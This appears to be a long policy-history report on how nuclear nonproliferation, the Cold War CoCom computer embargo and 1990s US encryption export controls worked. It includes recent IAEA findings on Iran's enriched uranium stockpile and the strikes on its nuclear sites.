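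South Korea gave way partly because it depended on American protection. Both superpowers offered allies such protection on the understanding that they would forgo nuclear weapons, which fits the restraint of West Germany, Japan and the Warsaw Pact countries. It fits other cases poorly, since Britain and France built their own weapons inside NATO and Sweden gave up its programme without a formal ally. A guarantee can also lose its value. Ukraine handed over the Soviet weapons on its soil in return for economic and security assistance, and Russia later invaded it. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, reports talk of national weapons in Poland, Japan and South Korea as American guarantees become less credible. If any of them built weapons while inspections and export controls stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the guarantees had been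 a major reason for their restraint.

Sanctions have a mixed record against states already committed to getting nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, but that record may understate their effect. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argued in 2014 that sanctions work mainly as a threat. Governments that rely on the United States avoid starting a programme, so sanctions are imposed on the countries least likely to yield. Military force has been used less often. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Syria didn't rebuild its reactor, but Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment.

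Norms are the hardest explanation to test. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region, and Robichaud thinks the general norm against acquiring the bomb may be more significant than guarantees, controls or pressure. But a government that doesn't want nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing a treaty against them, so a long list of signatures partly reflects lack of interest. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) offers one explanation for that lack of interest, which is that leaders who rely on foreign trade and investment to stay in power have more to lose from a bomb programme than leaders who keep their economies closed.

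These causes overlapped. In the decade after 1968 the same country might join the treaty, receive a promise of protection and lose a supplier, and a dozen serious cases are too few to separate the effects statistically. The control of material probably helped most by making a bomb programme slow and visible, which left time for allies to bargain or for a new government to end the project. It did much less against a government determined to finish. Pakistan, for example, got the bomb after Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led the country in the 1970s, said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get it.

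### Iraq, North Korea and the Khan network

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited the facilities Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a covert weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site they were visiting. One of its enrichment methods used giant electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had, and export-control officials had paid little attention to such equipment because they thought it obsolete. UN inspection teams found and dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA developed the Additional Protocol in response to Iraq and to similar discoveries elsewhere.

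In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors caught the cheating but couldn't stop it. When North Korea admitted them in 1992, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions and a larger amount. A deal with the United States froze the main reactor from 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, invoked a clause that lets any member leave the NPT on three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had at least ten years to act after the cheating was detected, but they found no response that was both acceptable to them and strong enough to stop the programme.

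The third case was a failure of export control. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco, the European enrichment company. He went home with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, trading companies in Dubai shipped them under false descriptions, and engineers who had worked for legitimate European suppliers helped. Khan's network collapsed after German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying parts to Libya in October 2003.

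The Suppliers Group had assumed that a few governments could control the necessary skills and machines because their own companies held them. Khan's associates came from inside that supply chain, and once they had copied the designs, buyers no longer needed a licensed exporter. This is foreign availability, meaning that a target can get an equivalent from outside the control regime. Robichaud nevertheless thinks the controls worked surprisingly well against the network. Libya's failure to get a plant working after years of buying parts supports that judgement, but Iran's history counts against it, because the first centrifuges Iran installed at Natanz were copies of Khan's model.

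### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran joined the NPT at the start and has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. A 2015 agreement with other powers limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67% in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond that limit. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Inspectors continued to visit the declared plants almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

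Because of those visits, the agency knew the size of the stockpile quite precisely until mid-2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts it at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60% enrichment, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities of 25 kg each.

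Uranium enriched to 60% needs little more work to become bomb material. If the plant leaves its waste at 20%, enriching a bomb's worth from 60% to 90% takes about 60 units of separative work, compared with 5,400 from natural uranium. A few hundred basic centrifuges could do this last step in months, in a much smaller building than the halls at Natanz. Once a state has such a stock, the large enrichment plant is no longer much of a chokepoint, and the main safeguard is knowing where the material is.

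On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the strikes on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

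Some inspections resumed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how to restart them, and by late February 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 undamaged facilities except a power station in the early stages of construction. Iran kept them out of every bombed site. It declared the Cairo agreement terminated after another critical vote by the board in November 2025, which its foreign minister said had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Iran replied that normal safeguards were untenable in the circumstances.

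On 28 February, two days after a round of talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Heavy fighting wound down in April without a settlement. Since the attack, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station.

The IAEA board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The formal reason was still the old uranium traces. The board had put off the referral three times since its finding of June 2025, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the exercise futile in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council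 over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, or whether the plant held any uranium. The agency aims to detect a missing bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, and 17 months had passed. It has said it believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium is still at one site, which leaves up to half of the stock without even a rough location. At the board meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

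Opponents of the strikes can argue that force destroyed a working system of inspection. Before June 2025 the IAEA could account for almost all of the 60% stock and had "no indication" of a systematic programme to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification*. The bombing stopped a visit to the new plant on the day it was due. In Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*, Iranian deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi complains that the attackers disrupted verification and then used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution. Both rounds of attacks followed critical IAEA findings. Other governments may conclude that disclosing a plant's location to inspectors also reveals it to a future attacker, and that North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, has fared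 better than Iran.

Supporters of force can reply that inspectors had recorded Iran's progress towards a bomb but had not stopped it. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to 60%. Iran had restricted access for four years before the first strike and had never explained the traces, and vetoes made Security Council action unlikely. The strikes wrecked the known enrichment plants, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in late 2025 that they had delayed Iran's ability to acquire a weapon "considerably". The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in October 2026 he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. He has warned, however, that a country with Iran's knowledge can rebuild.

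The strikes removed enrichment capacity that Iran would need years to replace, but they also ended reliable knowledge of a uranium stockpile that Iran could enrich to weapons grade with very little capacity. If the uranium is buried beyond Iran's reach, the attackers may have gained more than they lost. If Iran has moved even 50 kg to a small hidden plant, the attackers may have lost their best chance of noticing it. Satellites can show trucks at a tunnel entrance but not what the trucks carry, so outside observers can't yet tell which of these happened.

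Neither Iran nor the United States seemed in a hurry to find out. In November Gharibabadi said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met, while President Trump suggested that his country did not need a deal.

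## The Western embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

Unlike IAEA safeguards, the Western embargo had a few named targets: the Soviet Union, its European allies and China. American firms also dominated the supply of computers. The United States and its allies coordinated the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in January 1950. Its founders were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Japan and six others had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s.

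CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish its members. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), American aid kept its members cooperating at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act let Washington cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom lasted almost another forty years. West German, French and Japanese officials complained about it but agreed that the Soviet Union should not get military technology.

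The committee kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which included computers. Members could sell some goods on that list in limited quantities or on condition that they monitored the use, but they embargoed the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958.

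A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask the committee for an exception, and any member could veto it. Vetoes were rare. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up most of it. About half the requests came from American firms, because they led the industry. Governments could also overrule the committee by declaring a national interest, and did so about a dozen times in thirty years. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

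### What the embargo did to Soviet computing

Soviet engineers were close to the leaders at first, completing the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe in 1951 (Goodman, 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). The country fell behind over the next decade, partly through its own choices. Its planners saw computers mainly as calculators for scientists and engineers, and favoured analogue machines, which represent numbers by voltages or currents. The country also had no equivalent of the American companies that sold office machines to businesses and soon sold them computers. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the important M-20 and M-220 models in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them. Soviet restrictions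 on foreign travel also kept specialists from learning from Western colleagues.

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy IBM's System/360, a highly successful family of compatible computers, and called their version Ryad. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that they collected designs by virtually every means they had. Time magazine reported that KGB agents had evidently taken an IBM 360 from West Germany, but the CIA thought that published and proprietary documents had helped more than captured machines. The copies varied in quality. An East German model ran IBM's operating system unmodified, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a Soviet model.

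In the mid-1970s the CIA put the Soviet lag in computers at about seven years, based on when IBM and its Soviet-bloc imitators started producing similar models. IBM's 360 models first appeared in 1964 and 1965, and production of the Ryad copies began in 1972. The CIA expected the gap to widen, with Soviet users in the late 1980s working on machines comparable to Western ones from the early 1970s. Comparing production dates shows the age of a design but not how many machines customers could get or how well they worked. Soviet maintenance and software were poor, so the practical gap was probably larger. Other Western estimates ranged from three years to ten or more, depending on the technology.

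The fastest Soviet machines lagged further. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that the most powerful Soviet computer to reach series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, performed 94 million floating-point operations per second (Mflops) with ten processors. The American Cray-1 of 1976 had a theoretical peak of 160 Mflops.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the embargo. An early CIA report on Ryad credited CoCom and American rules with keeping out the machinery for mass-producing integrated circuits, but it also blamed the slow Soviet economic system. Much of the gap opened before the Soviet Union had tried very hard to buy Western computers. Copying IBM then reduced design work and risk, but it also committed Soviet engineers to following IBM's next product. In a history thesis, Cappiello (2010) argues that Western controls and Soviet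 policy together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected.

The embargo seems to have worked best on supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues found few cases of a target country secretly acquiring and using one, and called the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations". These machines were huge, few customers bought them, and the makers' own staff installed and serviced them. Chip-making equipment was easier to buy piecemeal. In *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lichenstein (1987) wrote that by 1982 the CIA believed the Soviet Union had acquired enough of this equipment to meet all its military needs for high-quality microelectronics.

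### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom relied on each government to police its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computerised controllers. CoCom rules forbade the sale, so the sellers described simpler equipment in their export papers.

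An employee of a trading firm involved in the deal eventually informed CoCom. Lichenstein complains that the Japanese government delayed for two years before following up, and that any fine would be trivial for a company of Toshiba's size. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and a Kongsberg subsidiary for three years.

NATO navies tracked Soviet submarines largely by propeller noise, and Lichenstein expected the sale to harm the alliance badly. The damage is uncertain because Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived, and a spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Still, the incentives were plainly bad, since two firms kept the proceeds while all the allies bore the military consequences. The American veto could not stop the sale because nobody had declared it honestly.

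### Foreign availability

An embargo can fail even when nobody cheats, if the target can get the goods from other sources. In 1962 the United States got NATO to order a halt to sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the order and Japan was not in NATO. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the pipeline opened about a year late and that the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

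American exporters argued that such controls only moved sales to their competitors. Congress eventually made foreign availability a legal test. A 1988 amendment let the government keep a national security control that its allies did not share only if it found that no foreign equivalent was available, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

The United States was almost the only source of supercomputers until Japanese firms became serious competitors in the early 1980s. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control exports jointly. That kept the number of suppliers small but did not stop other countries from building fast machines out of ordinary parts. India's weather bureau received a Cray supercomputer in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, tired of the restrictions and the price, linked 64 commercially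 available processors to make the Param 8600, introduced in 1992. Its theoretical peak speed was 1,500 Mflops, about nine times that of the Cray-1.

### Finding the level that officials could control

The US government defined a supercomputer as any computer above a performance threshold. Exporters needed a special licence to sell one abroad, and the buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance or audits of what the machine was doing. From 1991 officials measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), which they calculated from the hardware and which were roughly equivalent to Mflops.

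In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart to work out where the threshold should be. Their method starts with a lower bound, below which control is impractical. The analyst finds the most powerful computer that officials and manufacturers cannot realistically track, and the most powerful one that target countries can make or get from outside the regime. The more powerful of the two sets the bound.

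A computer is harder to track if it is small enough to move easily, needs no special cooling, is sold by dealers rather than the manufacturer, or can be bought second-hand. Companies told the researchers that they would lose track of a model once between 200 and several thousand were in use. Scalability, meaning how easily an owner can add processors, also makes computers harder to control. A customer could buy a small Silicon Graphics Challenge for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processor boards until it had as many as 36 processors. The full version might cost over a million dollars and exceed the threshold, but the manufacturer might never learn of the upgrade. The researchers assumed that a model of this kind became uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment.

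The upper bound comes from military uses. The researchers asked people who designed weapons, broke codes or ran military systems for the smallest computer that would be useful for each job. They ignored jobs that an uncontrollable computer could already do. Of the remaining jobs, the least demanding sets the upper bound, because a higher threshold would release the computers needed for it. A government can choose any threshold between the two bounds. If no important job needs more than an uncontrollable computer, the policy no longer has a purpose.

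The researchers put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops for mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of research and weapons-design uses began at around 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A threshold could still be set between the lower bound and these uses, but it would soon have to be raised.

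The bounds are approximate, because controllability is partly a matter of judgement and better software can reduce the computing power that a job needs. The researchers also largely set aside clusters of workstations, which export officers could hardly control. A cluster of about 16 workstations could match an integrated machine on many problems, but did badly where processors had to exchange data constantly, as in weather prediction. The researchers suspected that uncontrollable computers could already do most military jobs, or would be able to by 2000.

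### The rising threshold

The US government had already given up trying to control exports of personal computers. Manufacturers around the world were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. The control thresholds for supercomputers then rose as follows.

| Date | American threshold |
|---|---|
| December 1988, proposed | 160 Mflops, the peak of the Cray-1 |
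| June 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |
| October 1995, announced | 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones, in countries such as Russia and China |
| July 1999, announced | 12,300 Mtops for civilian buyers and 6,500 for military ones, in the same countries |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 63-fold between 1991 and 1999, doubling about every 16 months. By early 2002 it was 190,000 Mtops, nearly a thousand times the 1991 figure. By the 1995 study's reasoning, the limit of 2,000 Mtops for military buyers was out of date when President Clinton announced it, because machines more than twice as powerful were already beyond control.

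The Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the late 1980s, shows why the limits had to move. Each of its processors ran at about 167 million cycles a second and could complete two floating-point operations per cycle, for a peak of about 333 Mflops. A single processor was well above the 1991 threshold. In 1995 the Digital Equipment Corporation was selling workstations with an Alpha chip that ran at 300 million cycles a second and could also complete two operations per cycle, for a peak of 600 Mflops. The Cray could move data to and from memory much faster, so peak speed overstates the workstation's relative performance, but Goodman and colleagues agreed that single-processor workstations now matched or beat a one-processor Y-MP. Resellers and dealers sold these workstations, and no one company could track every sale.

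This happened because developing a new processor and building the factory for it cost billions of dollars, which only the mass market could repay. Supercomputer makers increasingly used the same chips as workstation makers. Supercomputers had been specialised products from a few firms, but now they could be assembled from parts anyone could buy, which removed the chokepoint. Policy lagged behind these changes. In February 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics asked the newly elected Clinton to raise the limits because the company's workstations now exceeded them, but a new limit took another year. Officials had to negotiate each change with industry, other agencies and Japan. American officials returned to performance thresholds in 2022, for AI chips.

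CoCom's members dissolved it on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet collapse removed its main target. In July 1996 they and other states, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains common lists of arms and dual-use goods but names no adversary. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and none can veto another's sale. *Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000), a report for Congress, notes that this looser system made it more likely that a buyer the United States had refused could get the same product from an ally.

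### The price of the embargo

Even when CoCom worked, it was slow. Members had 18 days, plus extensions, to decide on an exception, but American agencies regularly missed the deadline. A draft report by a presidential task force found that seeking CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most American cases. As late as 2000, when the lists were shorter, Elwell counted 10,000 to 12,000 American export licence applications a year, each of which might take weeks or months.

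The United States also required foreign companies to get its permission before reselling American products, even to other allies. European executives told Goodman that the paperwork had led manufacturers to choose Japanese components, according to the press report *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* (1988). Allies suspected that Washington held up their sales to help its own firms, while American businessmen thought that France, West Germany and Japan let their companies evade the rules. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, but he reversed the decision the next year. A French company eventually got the contract.

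In 1987 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published an estimate of the total cost. William Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put it at $9.3 billion for 1985, with 188,000 jobs lost. Lost exports made up most of this, with $5.9 billion to Western countries and $1.4 billion to communist ones. The rest came from paperwork, refused licences, lost profits and reduced research, at about $0.5 billion each.

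Finan had trade evidence for only one industry, analytic instruments, where controls seemed to have reduced exports by 7 to 12%. He took 10% as the loss on individually licensed exports to most CoCom countries, then adjusted it up or down for other destinations and types of licence, partly by subjective judgement. He calculated the jobs figure by multiplying $7.3 billion of lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion. Finan considered the total conservative because it left out, for example, small firms that never tried to export. But the total counts some losses twice, since profits and research budgets come partly out of sales it already includes.

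Elwell's more basic objection is that the economy loses only part of the value of a lost export order, because the factory's workers and machines can usually make something else. Elwell guesses from studies of other trade policies that the loss is 5 to 35% of the missing exports. For Finan's $7.3 billion, that is about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion a year. The true cost could be higher if smaller markets also slowed innovation, but Elwell finds the evidence for this uncertain.

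The Pentagon rejected the panel's conclusions. Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary whose office oversaw the controls, suggested that the panel's members cared more about profits than security, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* (1987). The panel included executives of high-technology firms, but its chairman, Lew Allen, had led both the Air Force and the National Security Agency, and its members included a former defence secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA.

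Lichenstein's defence of the controls is more substantial. In 1984 the government refused licences on national security grounds for only $58.2 million of exports, less than 0.03% of the total. The Warsaw Pact had larger forces, so the West's military advantage rested on better technology. Every year of delay in a Soviet weapon therefore saved the allies money they would have spent on countering it. Lichenstein cites a Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology was costing Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. If controls prevented further costs of even a fifth of that amount, their benefits were greater than the costs that Elwell's method suggests.

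The refusal rate leaves out sales that customers never sought because they expected delays. The Pentagon's figure covers technology the Soviet Union obtained despite the controls. The benefit of the controls depends on what the Soviet Union failed to get, or got late, which is much harder to estimate.

The averages also combine very different products. Finan estimated that 94% of American sales under licence were of goods below the highest level of military importance, and that about 97% went to Western countries. Foreign rivals could often supply the less critical goods, so controls on those goods lost the most business and did the least for security. Buyers had few alternatives for the most critical goods, and controlling these brought the greatest security benefit. The National Academies' panel therefore recommended a shorter list of critical technologies, with the same controls in all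 the supplying countries.

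## US export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed most of it as a munition and regulated its export under the same law as missiles. Anyone in the United States could use encryption of any strength, but a company needed a State Department licence to sell strong encryption abroad. An encryption program could leave the country over a telephone line, unlike the machines that CoCom's members had mostly been controlling.

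The controls were meant to protect the US government's ability to intercept foreign communications. A State Department official explained the reasoning in a lawsuit over the rules, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court decided in 1999. The official wrote that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers to hide their messages.

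A National Research Council committee of lawyers, computer scientists and former intelligence officials reviewed the policy in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). It concluded that the government wanted to delay the worldwide use of strong encryption and to influence what companies developed through its review of every exporter's product. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually make their work harder.

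The rules had exceptions. Banks could get strong encryption because the government wanted to protect the financial system, and from 1992 companies could export mass-market software fairly freely if its keys were only 40 bits long. The committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

### Key length

A key of n bits is a string of n ones and zeros, so it has 2^n possible values. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 (2^16) times as much work to search as 40-bit keys. A 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10^26 (2^88) times as much work as a 40-bit key.

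In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for a 40-bit key with a single graphics computer that tested 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 15 days, every 56-bit key about 2,750 years, and every 128-bit key more than 10^25 years. A computer a million times faster could try every 56-bit key in a day, but the 128-bit search would still be impractical.

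Researchers and volunteers broke both of the shorter lengths in public. The National Research Council describes the first two searches in this table.

| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
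| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 university workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | About 3 months |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and nearly 100,000 other computers | 22 hours |

The 1995 message was an order form that a customer might have sent to Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser. Damien Doligez, who found the key at the French research institute INRIA, pointed out that many people had access to as much computing power as he had used. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built the 1998 machine partly to show that a government agency could easily afford one.

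### Controlling something that can be copied

Officials could control encryption hardware much as they controlled other munitions, according to the National Research Council. Software was far harder to control because a disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other disk, and people can make unlimited perfect copies from a single one taken abroad. The same kind of copying is now possible with AI models that anyone can download. People can also carry encryption methods across a border in their heads.

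In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. The export rules covered encryption code on a disk but not the same code printed on paper, so in 1997 Zimmermann's company legally exported the code of a new version by publishing it as a set of books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

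Companies could also avoid the controls legally. An American firm could sell a product without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added its own. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption firm, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese scientists who would write new encryption software.

Foreign companies were also selling their own encryption products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES. The German company Brokat won half the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

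An industry lobby group partly funded the survey, and most of the new products in it came from web searches, so the count is weak evidence of how many people used the products or how secure they were. The National Research Council's committee had looked at brochures and manuals for some products listed in an earlier edition of the survey and found serious flaws. One British product allowed a key made from a single typed character, which an attacker could guess immediately however strong the encryption algorithm was. However, the committee had no reason to think comparable American products were any better.

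### The Bernstein case

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program, Snuffle, whose code filled fewer than four pages. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into short values that programs use to detect errors and verify signatures. Snuffle could turn a hash function into an encryption method, and Bernstein wrote it partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, instructions in English, or even his academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper after he sued.

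In May 1999 two of the three appeal judges ruled in Bernstein's favour. They reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code, the text that programmers write, much as mathematicians do in equations. The constitution's protection of free speech therefore limited the government's power to require a licence before publication. The export rules set no deadline once officials had referred an application to the president, and they barred courts from reviewing a refusal. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and that much software expresses nothing.

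The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought encryption code was mainly a tool, because most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. A federal judge in Ohio had reached the same conclusion in a similar case the year before.

The Bernstein ruling lasted less than five months, though people sometimes cite it as settled law that code is speech. In September a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case, and their order, also published as *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the earlier opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the full court never ruled. In 2000 another appeals court overturned the Ohio decision and held that the Constitution protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules were valid.

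### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to let people use strong encryption while keeping its own ability to decrypt their communications. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip. The government announced the chip in April 1993, and AT&T agreed to use it. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how it worked. Its author, Matt Blaze, was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time of the announcement.

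The Clipper chip encrypted each call with a new 80-bit key. Before the call began, the chip also sent a block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key that it had encrypted with a second key, unique to that chip. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to reconstruct the chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Investigators with authority for a wiretap could record the block, give the agencies the serial number, and combine the two halves to reconstruct the chip's key and decrypt the call's key. In return, companies could export products containing the chip despite their strong encryption.

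The scheme relied on every caller sending a genuine block. A receiving chip refused to decrypt a call until the block passed a check, but the check was a 16-bit code with only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could generate false blocks until one passed by chance. The two phones would then work normally, but investigators would recover nothing. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic goal of providing secure communication while allowing lawful wiretaps, and stressed that its use was voluntary.

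Because Clipper was voluntary, criminals could use other encryption. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a better check. A central store of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for spies, and Clipper required special hardware when free software could increasingly do the same job. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around Clipper, a telephone device that cost more than $1,000.

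### Relaxation, 1996 to 2000

Officials then promoted a similar idea, "key recovery", through the export rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the law put no limits on domestic use, so the government tried to influence products at home by controlling what companies could export. This could work because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product.

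At the end of 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export products of any key length if the products allowed key recovery. For two years, they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they committed to developing products that had it.

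In 1998 the government relaxed its controls on 56-bit products for customers generally, and let companies send stronger ones to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, insurers and some other customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes this as a retreat from key recovery. In September 1999 officials announced that companies could soon export encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to most users outside countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The new rules took effect in January 2000. By October the Commerce Department was allowing immediate export to the European Union and eight other countries, according to its *Encryption Policy* (2000).

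By then volunteers had broken DES, foreign products were multiplying, Bernstein had won in court and the software industry was lobbying hard. It is hard to say which mattered most.

### What the controls achieved

American officials had a reasonable case that export controls could work for a while. Software could spread freely, but few people installed separate encryption programs, and most used whatever came with their browser or operating system. A few American companies made those products, so the controls could limit the encryption that most people used by default. The National Research Council reports that the United States accounted for over half of the world's information technology sales, and that a 1996 government study found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption.

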